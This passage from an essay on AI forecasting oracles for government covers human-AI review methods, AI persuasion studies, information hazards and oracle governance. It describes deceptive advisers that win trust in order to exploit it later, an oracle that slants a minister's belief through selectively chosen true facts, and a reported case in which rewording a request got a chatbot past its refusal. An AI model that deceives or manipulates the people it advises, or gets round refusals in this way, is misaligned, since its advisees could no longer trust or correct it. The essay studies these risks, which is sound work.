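The second person does better than the first mainly because they have no earlier answer to defend. On these averages, though, they are right no more often than if they always followed the AI. In some of the datasets the method did beat the AI alone. It also catches about six of the 23 or so errors that the AI makes in every 100 cases, which matters a lot if those six are the dangerous ones. In about ten of the others, the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, so no second person looks at the case. The method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

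Explanations didn't remove this advantage. Berger and colleagues found their method more accurate than 11 of the 16 versions of advice with reasons that they compared it with. The three versions that beat it all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so their own opinions could add little.

The comparison has limits for a ministry. Berger and colleagues paired existing answers, so their results don't show how people behave when they know a colleague may overrule them. Most of the tasks were also classifications, not forecasts. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) applies the method to geopolitical forecasts, but first converts each probability to a yes or no. That would treat 51% and 95% as the same answer, and a minister deciding how many nurses to hire needs to know the difference.

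### Whether unaided skill fades

If people stop forecasting for themselves, they may get worse at it and so less able to notice a bad answer. Berger and colleagues cite research from 1983 to 2025 for this worry. They compared people with and without advice but didn't follow anyone over time, so their own data can't show whether skill declined.

During the pilot, Ming found about 43% less of one type of brain activity in people who mostly adopted the AI's answers than in people without AI. Some researchers associate this activity with mental effort, but the link is contested, and Ming measured only seven people. Even if people think less hard about a task when they use AI, they may not be any worse at it later.

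In board games, by contrast, human play improved after people encountered programs better than any human, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own experiments concern persuasion. A player can try out a program's idea and see within an hour whether it wins, but a ministry official who adopts the oracle's forecast may wait months for the outcome, and can learn little from one outcome about whether the reasoning was sound. So neither better play in games nor a decline among doctors reading scans would show how an oracle affects people's foresight.

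To find out whether using the oracle changes how well analysts forecast on their own, a ministry could have all its analysts forecast unaided for a few months, then give the oracle to a random half of them for a year. It would then take the oracle away and compare how much each group's unaided scores had changed. Comparing analysts who chose to use the oracle with those who didn't would be less informative, since the keenest users might have been the weakest forecasters to begin with.

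Withholding answers might preserve some skill. Ming gave a separate group of 30 people a model that only asked questions, and 30% of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main group. But the group rated their satisfaction at between one and two out of ten.

### Persuasion by volume

An oracle meant only to inform can still persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026 and since revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how well AI and people could change minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight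 hours of paid research.

Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, and a chat with the AI by about 21p.

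Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

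Participants judged accuracy poorly. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. False claims persuaded them about as much as true ones.

Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and a minister might give less weight to an online chat than to an adviser she has known for years. But a government can close schools the day after a conversation, so even an effect that fades within months could change its decision.

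Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade people by providing information. A disinterested oracle would not be told to persuade, but a thorough one would still provide information. If the minister asks why beds will run short and gets 37 supporting claims in a few seconds, she will probably be more convinced than if she had got three, even if 30 of them restate the same hospital survey. Any false claims among them will convince her about as well as the true ones. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted AI advisers could help whole societies agree on what is true. He also fears that they might entrench people's existing beliefs with arguments that are convincing but not wise.

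A bare probability would be much less persuasive, but would give the minister nothing to check. A reasonable compromise is a short answer that gives the few most important considerations and shows which of them rest on the same evidence. She could then request the other considerations if she wanted them.

### Practising on chess

People might learn to handle an oracle that may be untrustworthy by practising where mistakes do little harm. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) propose using chess, because programs already play it far better than any human. A player would get advice from an oracle much stronger at chess than they are, without knowing whether it was built to help them win or to make them lose.

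If blindly following a friendly oracle raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and blindly following a hostile one lowers it by 40, blind trust helps on average only if the oracle is friendly more than two-thirds of the time. Miller and colleagues would set the probability of a friendly oracle below that threshold and test whether the player could still gain by choosing which advice to take. They would first train the oracles against an AI player over millions of games and record how likely the oracle had to be friendly before that player used its advice at all. The player would pick a move before seeing the advice and could then only keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, so that the researchers could see the oracle's influence.

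A simple game shows when a good record is evidence of good intentions. One of many doors hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The oracle recommends a door and the player opens one, and then they do this once more. If the first recommendation leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile oracle would never give away the great prize to keep the player from the small one. But suppose one door hides a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, and that works only on the second turn. A hostile oracle would give up the prize to lead the player into the trap, so a good first recommendation is no evidence of good intentions. Likewise, a thousand correct answers to minor questions don't show that a ministry can trust the oracle's answer about an epidemic.

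An informal test, *Deception Chess*, used human advisers instead. The player had one honest adviser and two deceptive ones, all very roughly 700 rating points stronger than he was. He beat a computer opponent, but afterwards thought it 70% likely that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had mostly given good advice to gain the player's trust, and the game ended before the deceiver could exploit it. He had also warned that the player's queen might get trapped, a danger he thought he was making up. A chess program later showed that the danger was real, so the warning had saved the player from a serious mistake.

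The player said he had tried to judge the moves instead of the advisers, and that recognising a good move was much easier than finding one. Judging the moves works only if the player understands them. In a second game, with stronger advisers, a newcomer to chess ran short of time, took a piece on a deceiver's advice while the honest adviser protested, and lost. The organiser ran only those two games, too few to support a general conclusion.

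Near the end of the first game, the honest adviser recommended a sound sacrifice that everyone else found suspicious, and the player rejected it. The adviser wondered afterwards whether he should have avoided moves that looked odd, even when he thought they were right. An oracle that adapted its answers in this way would be choosing them for their effect on the reader, which Bengio and colleagues try to keep out of training. The chess oracles would all have a stake in the result, so they could teach people about advisers of that kind but not about a predictor with no stake.

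### What a user can do

The minister should write down her own estimate, and her main reason for it, before she opens the oracle's answer. Otherwise she can't tell later how much the answer changed her estimate or whether the change improved it. Her officials should do the same before they meet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence on forecasts, because many people privately consult the same source. If ten officials have all asked the oracle before a meeting, their agreement is little better as evidence than one opinion.

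Writing down an estimate also carries a risk, because people tend to defend what they have written. The participants who used AI to check their own guesses had the worst scores in Ming's pilot, and those in Berger and colleagues' data usually rejected correct advice that contradicted them. The minister can guard against this by deciding in advance how to combine her estimate with the oracle's, for example by giving the oracle's a weight of 0.8 if past scores support that. She should depart from the rule only for a reason she can state, such as a nurses' strike that was missing from the oracle's information. She should also give the oracle the rule, since a self-consistent forecast depends on how people will react to it.

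She should also ask for the strongest consideration against the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) offers some support for this. In some sessions, people joined a chat room and saw arguments that two language models had written. Because a larger number of claims persuades people, the minister should ask for one consideration on each side, both the same length. She would do better to ask "What single fact, if true, would lower this forecast most, and how could we check it by Friday?" than to request a list of objections.

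Finally, the ministry should have its staff make some forecasts and decisions, chosen at random, without the oracle. If 40 analysts each make one forecast a week and the ministry withholds the oracle's answer for a random tenth of those forecasts, it collects about 200 unaided forecasts a year. These keep the analysts in practice, show whether their skill is fading, and provide the scores needed to decide how much weight to give the oracle. The ministry shouldn't withhold answers in the middle of an epidemic, when doing so could harm patients. But it can rehearse for one by giving its staff the early data from an old outbreak that they don't recognise, and having them decide about the schools and the nurses without the oracle.

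## How true answers can still do harm

Suppose every answer an oracle gives is free, true and understood by everyone who reads it. A rational person deciding alone then has nothing to lose, on average, by asking, because they can always ignore the answer, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) notes. The statistician David Blackwell developed the theory behind this result. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls one source of information more informative than another if, in every possible decision, its user can achieve any result that the other source would allow.

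The minister can spend £4 million on nurses to prevent a bed shortage that would do £10 million of harm. If she puts the chance of a shortage at 30%, she hires nobody and her expected loss is £3 million. If the oracle instead forecasts 70% in a third of such cases and 10% in the rest, she hires after the higher forecast, which costs £4 million, and accepts an expected loss of £1 million after the lower one. Her average loss falls to £2 million. If the oracle only ever gave forecasts of 20% or 35%, she would never hire, so the forecasts would neither help nor harm her. Even with the more useful oracle, she can be unlucky in a particular year if she hires after a 70% forecast and there would have been enough beds anyway.

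The result fails for groups because people react to what others know. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the example of two competing manufacturers. Suppose they make masks at no cost, and the price in pounds is 12 minus their total output in millions. If neither sees the other's plans, each makes 4 million masks and earns £16 million. If the second firm can see what the first has made, the first makes 6 million. The second firm's best reply is to make 3 million, which earns it only £9 million and the first firm £18 million. The second firm would like to ignore what it has seen and still make 4 million, but that would earn it only £8 million, and the first firm knows this.

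Blackwell's result extends to zero-sum contests, where more information can't hurt the player who receives it. But the opponent loses whatever that player gains.

### Two farmers and a forecast

Forecasts can also hurt people who aren't competing. Suppose one farmer works a hill where crops grow only in wet years, and another works a valley where they grow only in dry years. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer harvests 100 sacks in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Each farmer's well-being, or utility, is the square root of the number of sacks, so the first 50 sacks matter much more than the next 50.

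If the farmers agree to share whatever grows, each is certain to get 50 sacks, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07. But if an oracle publishes a true weather forecast before they agree, the farmer who is about to harvest 100 sacks has no selfish reason to share them. Without sharing, each farmer has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, so the expected utility before the forecast is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. At that point, both would have preferred that the oracle not publish the forecast.

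The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that true information can leave people worse off. He imagines a community of identical people who own claims to corn and can trade them but can't grow any more. As a group, he argues, they should pay nothing to learn next year's conditions, because prices would change but everyone would end up with the same corn. If people's holdings differ and they dislike risk, he shows, they would even pay an expert not to reveal the future before they had traded.

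Foreknowledge becomes useful to a community once people can change what they produce. In the farmers' case, a forecast might let the lucky farmer plant more. But the good harvest would have to double to 200 sacks to make up for the lost insurance, since half of √200 is also 7.07. The harm comes from hearing the forecast before signing the agreement. If the farmers sign first, they keep the insurance and can still use the forecast, sharing any extra crop.

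Two regions that don't know where an epidemic will strike have good reason to promise each other nurses. Once the oracle predicts which region will be hit, the other has less to gain from such a promise. A ministry can't hold back a forecast for months while the regions negotiate, so it should get them to sign an agreement before an epidemic threatens.

Keeping the forecast secret would be a poor substitute. In Hirshleifer's example, the only person who knows which conditions are coming can sell claims to corn that will never grow and increase their own supply from 200 units to about 333, at other people's expense. They might even keep investing in the wrong crop, because uninformed buyers still pay more for it. Everyone invests in the right crop only when the information becomes public.

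### Forecasts of a rival's strength

A true forecast can also start a war. Suppose two countries, Arden and Brill, dispute a territory worth 100 to each. They are equally strong, and a war would settle the dispute permanently, but each would suffer losses of 10 whoever won. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 40.

An oracle then tells Arden that Brill will soon be strong enough to win nine wars in ten. At that point Brill could expect 80 from a war, so it would accept no less in a settlement, and Arden would be left with 20 at most. Arden expects 40 if it attacks now. Brill might sincerely promise to keep dividing the territory equally, but Arden knows that Brill would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

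Political scientists call an attack for this reason a preventive war, and they call Brill's inability to guarantee its future behavior a commitment problem. The ancient historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. An oracle would make such fears more precise. If Arden expects half the territory while the two remain equal, and a fifth if Brill pulls ahead, it gains by attacking once the chance of Brill pulling ahead exceeds one in three. A government that guessed the chance was 20% would keep the peace, but a reliable forecast of 80% would give it a reason to fight.

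If war would be too damaging, the forecast may start an arms race instead. A country that learns its rival will have a new weapon in five years has a reason to build one in four. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) argues that a country with a large military lead may be safer if it slows its research, because its discoveries will eventually leak and faster research may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. A true forecast that the rival is catching up makes that restraint harder to maintain.

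But shared information can also prevent a war. Suppose Arden and Brill are equally strong, but each believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 60 from fighting and demands at least that much. Together they demand at least 120, but the territory is worth only 100, so no division satisfies both. If both trust an oracle that puts each side's chance at 50%, each expects only 40 from fighting and will accept anything above that, so they can make a deal.

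Correcting a mistake about two countries' present strength tends to make a deal easier, while news of a coming shift in strength can make a deal impossible to keep. Early warning from an oracle might still help if it gave the countries time to agree on limits that each could verify, though the oracle can't make their promises binding.

Even the truth about present strength can invite an attack. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. The example then gives the defender a truthful oracle that is on its side and can publish proof of the defender's strength. When the defender is strong, the oracle publishes the proof, the attacker stays away, and the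 payoff rises to 3. But when the oracle publishes nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, and the payoff drops to −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The defender would be better off if the oracle had committed in advance never to discuss the subject.

### Which information hazards an oracle would raise

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards by the form in which the information spreads and by the kind of harm it does. The following types from his longer list matter most for a ministry that publishes its oracle's answers.

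| Hazard | How the harm comes about | A question that could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | An opponent learns something useful | In which week will the army have most soldiers off sick? |
| Commitment | A threat or promise is no longer credible | Will the ministry rescue hospitals that overspend? |
| Norm | People abandon a rule when they learn what others do | How many people break quarantine without getting caught? |
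| Unveiling | People stop supporting a protection they now know they won't need | Which regions will the epidemic spare? |
| Evocation | The way of describing a fact sets off a harmful reaction | What happens on a ward that runs out of oxygen? |

The farmers' lost insurance is an example of an unveiling hazard. Bostrom extends the idea to politics, where wealthy people might stop supporting a social safety net if they could be certain that neither they nor their grandchildren would ever use it. He doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. A ministry can therefore use his list to notice a risk, but can't decide from the list alone whether to withhold an answer.

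Dangerous know-how is the most familiar risk. Bostrom calls it a data hazard when the harm comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and an idea hazard when a general idea can cause harm without such details. For example, before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, the idea of using fission to make one could have been enough to prompt a capable team to try.

An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea helps someone do harm. This can happen even when the idea and its details are already public, because that person would otherwise have too many possibilities to investigate. If 1,000 published ideas look promising and only one works, trying them in random order takes about 500 attempts on average. If an oracle narrows the list to three that include the right one, the average falls to two. The oracle has revealed no method, so a filter that blocks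 only instructions would let the answer through. A low-bandwidth oracle could still pick the right idea from a list.

A well-meaning question can easily produce a true answer that does harm. A ministry might ask which kind of attack its hospitals are least prepared for so that it can fix the weakness, but the answer is just as useful to an attacker. Mattsson and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad class of contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If public advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing ability can use it to work out his. The proof works because finding either side's best strategy from scratch is hard, but deriving one from the other is comparatively easy. Most real conflicts aren't purely competitive, and the theorem doesn't apply if the oracle can advise the defender in private.

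Refusing to answer can also reveal information. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers that someone is trying to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If an oracle refused only the questions with dangerous answers, somebody could ask about all 1,000 ideas and use the refusals to identify the dangerous ones. The scaffold that Bengio and colleagues propose could leak information in this way unless it also accounted for what a refusal would reveal.

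Silence is safer when it covers several possibilities that call for different actions. Mattsson and colleagues describe another game with four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation guarantees victory for the defender in two and for the attacker in the other two. If the oracle always announces the situation, each side wins half the time. If it speaks only in the two that favour the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time. The attacker can tell from the silence that he is in one of his two good situations, but they require opposite moves and he doesn't know which one he is in.

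### Steering with true statements

An oracle that gives reasons has to choose which facts to mention, and the choice can determine what a reader believes. Suppose 20 towns closed their schools, and in ten of them infections then fell faster than in neighbouring towns. Each town has a 75% chance of a faster fall if closures work and a 50% chance if they don't. Seeing it in only ten of the 20 is strong evidence that closures don't work. A minister who initially gave closures a 50% chance of working should now lower that to about 5%.

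An oracle that favoured closures could name five of the ten towns where infections fell faster and describe each one accurately. If the minister took them for a random sample, she would multiply the odds that closures work by 0.75/0.5, or 1.5, for each town. Her estimate would rise from 50% to 88% because she was wrong about how the oracle chose its examples. If she had known that it was reporting only successes, she would have learned almost nothing, because at least five towns out of 20 would very probably show a faster fall whether closures worked or not.

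Even if the oracle were required to give complete answers, no minister could read them in full, and the oracle's choice of what to put on the first page could still influence her. The way accurate facts are presented can also influence her, which Bostrom calls an evocation hazard. For example, a vivid account of one child's death will affect her differently from a line in a table reporting the same death.

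A duty to be even-handed would work here, because describing equal numbers of successes and failures would reflect the evidence. It would fail if only two of the 20 towns had succeeded. An oracle that described two successes and two failures would then make lopsided evidence look balanced, and would leave the minister's probability at 36% when the full record justified less than one in 100,000.

A better rule is to summarise the evidence without losing anything the decision depends on. The count does this here, because the minister can learn as much about whether closures work from "10 of 20" as from a list of the towns. Blackwell proved more generally that, for one person choosing an action under a fixed list of possible states of the world, the probability of each state given the evidence, starting from equal chances, is as useful as the evidence itself. The minister could therefore ask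 for the probability first, then the count, and then randomly chosen examples.

This doesn't remove selection entirely, because somebody still has to decide which possibilities go on the list. If the list covered infections but left out lost schooling, even a perfect answer would be too narrow. But the minister can see the list and object to it, whereas she can't see the facts an oracle has left out. Removing an oracle's stake in the outcome also removes its motive to slant the selection, though it could still choose unrepresentative examples by accident.

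### Accurate predictions about people

Some people object to forecasts about individuals, even accurate ones. Computer predictions already help decide who gets a loan, a job, an apartment or an organ transplant, according to the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI*. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that such predictions often bring about the outcomes they forecast. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a conversation about her book of that name, she describes a job applicant whom an algorithm rates as unemployable. Other employers use much the same algorithm or data, so they reject him too. He doesn't get a job, so the company that sells the algorithm counts its prediction as correct.

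If every employer uses the same algorithm and it wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants, those applicants have nowhere else to apply. Ten employers who each made independent mistakes at that rate would almost never all reject the same good applicant. Véliz adds that people with unusual careers suffer most, because a system that looks for patterns among past employees has little to compare them with.

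In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz objects to self-fulfilling predictions and also to accuracy itself. She writes that predictions about people become more accurate because we are determining what they will do. For example, a jailer can easily forecast where a prisoner will spend the next day. She says that forecasting people's fates accurately brings us "that much closer to turning human beings into things", and she doesn't think accuracy is worth that.

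The claim that accurate predictions about people always come from controlling them is too strong. The jail example shows that control makes people predictable, but people can also be predictable when no one controls them. Someone who knows a friend well can predict that she will keep a promise, and she still keeps it freely. Likewise, an oracle can forecast how many parents will obey a school closure without taking away any parent's choice.

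Her worry is much more convincing when an institution uses a forecast to deny someone an opportunity. Suppose a ministry has 100 places for trainee nurses. An oracle correctly gives 100 applicants an 80% chance of finishing the course and another 100 a 20% chance. If the ministry admits only the first group, it can expect 80 new nurses, but about 20 of the people it turned away would also have finished. Although the forecast was accurate for the group, those 20 people lost a career because of it, and none of them can ever show that they would have succeeded.

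The best reply is that the ministry has to turn away 100 people whatever it does. If it drew all the names by lot, it would also reject people who would have finished, and it could expect only 50 nurses in the middle of a shortage. If it used interviews, it would be relying on the interviewers' predictions, which may be less accurate and harder to check. The ministry could also use forecasts to create opportunities for the second group, by asking what would raise their chances. It might learn, say, that many of them would finish if the course provided childcare.

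That reply justifies using forecasts to allocate scarce places, but not letting one forecast exclude someone from every opportunity. The ministry could reserve ten of its 100 places for a lottery among the applicants with a 20% chance of becoming nurses. It would then expect 74 new nurses instead of 80, but ten people would get a chance they would otherwise have lost, and the ministry could check whether the oracle's low forecasts for such applicants were still correct.

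## Who may ask and who hears the answers

The owner of an oracle decides who may question it and which answers other people hear. In their 2012 article, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the first owner of a strong oracle would gain great power, and that competition to be first would reward haste. Confining the oracle doesn't help with this, because its owner can still act on the answers.

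An insider who learns one company's profits early can make money once, but a government with the only strong oracle could learn the lowest offer a rival would accept in every negotiation, which banks were about to fail, and which members of its own party were about to rebel.

Rivals building oracles would hurry. Suppose, for example, that Arden and Brill, the two countries from the last section, are each building one. Finishing first is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each country loses 100 if the winning oracle has a serious flaw, whoever built it. Six months of testing cuts the chance of such a flaw from 20% to 5%, but a country that skips the tests while its rival does them will certainly finish first. If both test or both skip, each has an even chance of finishing first.

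| What the countries do | Arden expects | Brill expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 45 | 45 |
| Arden skips the tests, Brill does them | 80 | −20 |
| Both skip the tests | 30 | 30 |

Arden and Brill each do better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them and each ends up with 30 instead of 45. Suppose instead that they have agreed to share the winning oracle equally, so that each gets 50 whoever finishes first. If both test, each still expects 45, but a country that skips the tests while the other runs them expects just 30. Rules about access therefore affect safety before anyone asks the oracle a question.

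The winner would have a strong incentive to break the agreement, so the two countries would have to set up joint control before either had won, for example by putting staff from both in the same building and requiring both countries to approve each question.

### Three kinds of owner

| Who controls access | Who gains most | Who can be harmed | What would make it break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company or government | The owner and its allies | Rivals and political opponents | Theft, or an owner who uses the oracle to stay in power |
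| A licensed public body | People whose questions it accepts | People whose questions it turns away | Political capture, or a better private oracle |
| Nobody, because access is open | People who had no good adviser before | Targets of attackers who use the same oracle | A serious attack planned with its help |

A single owner has the advantage of being able to keep dangerous answers secret, but outsiders can't tell what else it is keeping secret. A government could withhold its oracle's forecast of a shortage of hospital beds in a region that votes for the opposition until after the election. A company might sell its answers to hedge funds before it sold them to hospitals.

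A licence can separate control of the oracle from the profits of using it. It could bar the body's staff from trading on the answers and require them to record every question. This works only while the body has the best oracle available. If a private oracle were two years ahead, ministers would quietly use it instead, and the public record would cover only the less important questions.

Open access does the most to limit the first owner's power, and thousands of users would find errors that a small staff would miss. It wouldn't make people equal, though, because a grain trader can act on a drought forecast, while a farmer without credit can't do much about it. Mattsson and colleagues add that any real system has limited computing resources, so somebody has already chosen whom it will serve.

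### When attackers and defenders share an oracle

Mattsson and colleagues begin their paper on impossible combinations of aims with a small experiment. They told the chatbot Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it refused. When they said instead that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and asked what to expect, it listed the strategies, so anyone who wants the list can get it by sending the second message.

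According to the theorem on public advice described in the last section, an attacker can work out his best strategy in every contest unless the oracle advises the defender in private or sometimes tells her less than she needs. Neither precaution helps if the attacker can already solve every such contest unaided.

One example shows how advice to one side can also help the other. A defender has guards of different strengths to divide between two sites, and the attacker's force is exactly half as strong as all the guards together. In a tie, the attacker has an even chance at the left site but always loses at the right one. His best plan depends on whether the guards can be split into two equally strong groups, which is very hard to work out when there are many of them. If they can, he should attack the left site two-thirds of the time; if they can't, half the time. If an oracle publishes the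 best way to post the guards, the attacker also learns whether an equal split is possible.

An oracle's advice can be worth more to someone when nobody else hears it. In another of their games, two people each choose one of two places to search for treasure, and they split it if they make the same choice, right or wrong. Without advice, each expects half. If an oracle tells only one of them where the treasure is, she gets all of it when the other guesses wrong and half when he guesses right, or three-quarters on average. If the oracle tells both, each gets half.

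A private oracle can also hurt its user if others know about it. Mattsson and colleagues describe a defender who must guess a hidden fact or decline to guess, where a wrong guess would be disastrous. Without an oracle she declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves her with a payoff of 3. If the attacker knows that an oracle will tell her the answer, he prepares for a correct guess and she gets only 2, so she would do better if she could prove she had no oracle.

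The obvious safeguard is to advise only people who have passed some check. Mattsson and colleagues note that AI companies already do this when they release their strongest models only to approved organisations at first. An oracle could also encrypt an answer so that only a known defender can read it, or ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy. But attackers can learn to imitate victims, and may behave well for months to get a valuable enough answer.

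Vetting works much better for a few organisations than for the public. Suppose one in 100,000 of an oracle's 50 million users intends serious harm, and a check catches 99% of them but wrongly turns away 1% of everyone else. Five of the 500 attackers get through, and about half a million honest people are refused.

The theorem covers only contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it is a weaker objection to open access than it may seem. It doesn't apply to forecasts of hospital bed demand during an epidemic, for example, because a virus can't use them to plan a response. The results do matter for questions about military defence, computer security and crime, so a public body could publish most answers and keep a vetted channel for those subjects.

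### Running a public oracle

Several institutions already publish forecasts that governments use, and each has had to settle some of the questions that a public oracle would face. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and the public finances. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for its member governments, and national weather services issue storm warnings.

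The law forbids Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to consider the effects of any policy except the government's own. This keeps it out of party politics, but it also stops the opposition from asking what its own tax plan would do. The Dutch forecasting bureau, the CPB, has costed parties' election programmes since 1986. The body that runs an oracle should follow the Dutch example, because much of an oracle's value comes from being able to ask it about alternatives. The body could reserve a share of the questions for opposition parties, regional governments and the courts, and publish who asked what.

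The body should announce in advance which whole subjects it will refuse, rather than read each answer and then decide whether to release it. Refusals then reveal little about which answers are dangerous. The refused subjects should include weapons and questions that help a government keep power, such as which journalists are about to publish something damaging. A judge could hear appeals in private, and should also see a sample of the questions the body accepted, since nobody appeals against those.

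Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) shows ministers several drafts of its forecast before a budget. They adjust their plans and the OBR adjusts the forecast to match, so the published figures already allow for the government's reaction. This is a slow, human way of finding a self-consistent answer. Everyone else is supposed to see the forecast only after the chancellor has announced the budget. In November 2025 the OBR's report became accessible online less than an hour early. Markets moved immediately, and the OBR's chair resigned within a week.

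The body in charge of an oracle has to decide who will hear an answer before it asks the question, because different audiences will react differently. In the earlier bed example, the chance of a shortage was 0.9 − p after the ministry heard a forecast of p, and the self-consistent forecast was 45%. If hospitals also hear the forecast and postpone operations, the chance might be 0.9 − 1.2p, which would make the self-consistent forecast about 41%. If the body asked for an answer meant only for the ministry, got 45% and then published it, the chance of a shortage would be 36%.

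The body should publish most forecasts promptly and at a fixed time, so that nobody can trade on them early. It may need to delay some, such as a forecast of a bank run, and should then give an auditor a sealed copy and a date for opening it. It might never publish answers that contain dangerous know-how, but the auditor should still know how many there are.

**How people challenge an answer.** In 2007 an IPCC report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound scientific source, and it stayed in the report for more than two years before the panel expressed regret. After an outside review, the panel adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors. Anyone challenging an oracle's answer should be able to submit the evidence it missed and have the body ask the question again with that evidence included. The body would publish both answers. In an emergency,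 the ministry would use the original answer until the new one was ready.

When two oracles disagree, the body should first check that both had the same data, the same question and the same assumed audience. If they did, it should publish the spread of their answers, as weather services do with their computer models, which often give different tracks for the same hurricane.

Disagreement between oracles may not affect the decision. The minister can still spend £4 million on nurses to prevent a shortage that would cost £10 million. One oracle forecasts a 30% chance of a shortage and the other 70%. On average, hiring is £1 million worse than doing nothing if the lower forecast is right and £3 million better if the higher one is. She should therefore hire unless she gives the lower forecast more than three-quarters of the weight.

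### How well existing forecasters do

Weather forecasters have the best record, and they get the most practice because they can check their forecasts every day. The useful range of their forecasts has grown by roughly a day per decade. Climate projections take much longer to test. In a 2020 paper, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten matched, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the emissions modellers had assumed and the real ones.

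Climate projections are useful for thinking about oracles. Climate scientists give a projection for each of several emissions paths rather than predicting which path governments will take, so a government that cuts emissions in response to a projection doesn't make it wrong.

Budget forecasts are worse, partly for political reasons. In 2011 the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts in 33 countries and found that they overestimated budget balances three years ahead by an average of about 1.5% of national income. He praised Chile, where independent experts estimate the long-run copper price and growth rate on which the budget depends. But independence doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Britain's independent Office for Budget Responsibility had no obvious motive for optimism, yet for most of its first decade it kept predicting a recovery in productivity that didn't come.

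Formal independence also gives limited protection when a forecast is unwelcome. In September 2022 the British government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Its borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to buy bonds, and Parliament later passed a law to stop governments from bypassing the OBR on major measures. In the United States in 2019, President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and a local weather office told the public that it did not. The office's parent agency then issued an unsigned statement disavowing the local forecasters.

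The effect on decisions varies just as much. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that more people died in tornadoes in parts of the United States where false alarms had been more common, presumably because fewer people took shelter. Governments have formally approved the IPCC's climate assessments since 1990, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. People take cover from a storm because the warning is about their own house in the next hour. An oracle's forecasts about the distant future would probably meet the same resistance as the IPCC's, however accurate they were.

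The comparison with an oracle fails in at least two ways. Outside economists can build a rival budget model and argue with the OBR about a particular assumption, but nobody could rework by hand the reasoning of an oracle that was much better than any human forecaster. The existing bodies also cover narrow subjects. No chancellor can use the OBR to find out how to win an election or ruin a rival, so these bodies have never had to resist the temptations that a general oracle would create. Their record supports independent staff, fixed publication times and regular scoring, but it offers very little evidence about whether such rules would hold when people had much more to gain by breaking them.

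### Standards for truthful AI

A public body could license one oracle, but people would also hear from many other AI systems. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made the first full proposal for a standard that would cover those systems. They argue that laws against lying fit AI badly because they often require proof of intent to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine. A single system could also tell personalised lies to millions of people without a human accomplice who might expose it.

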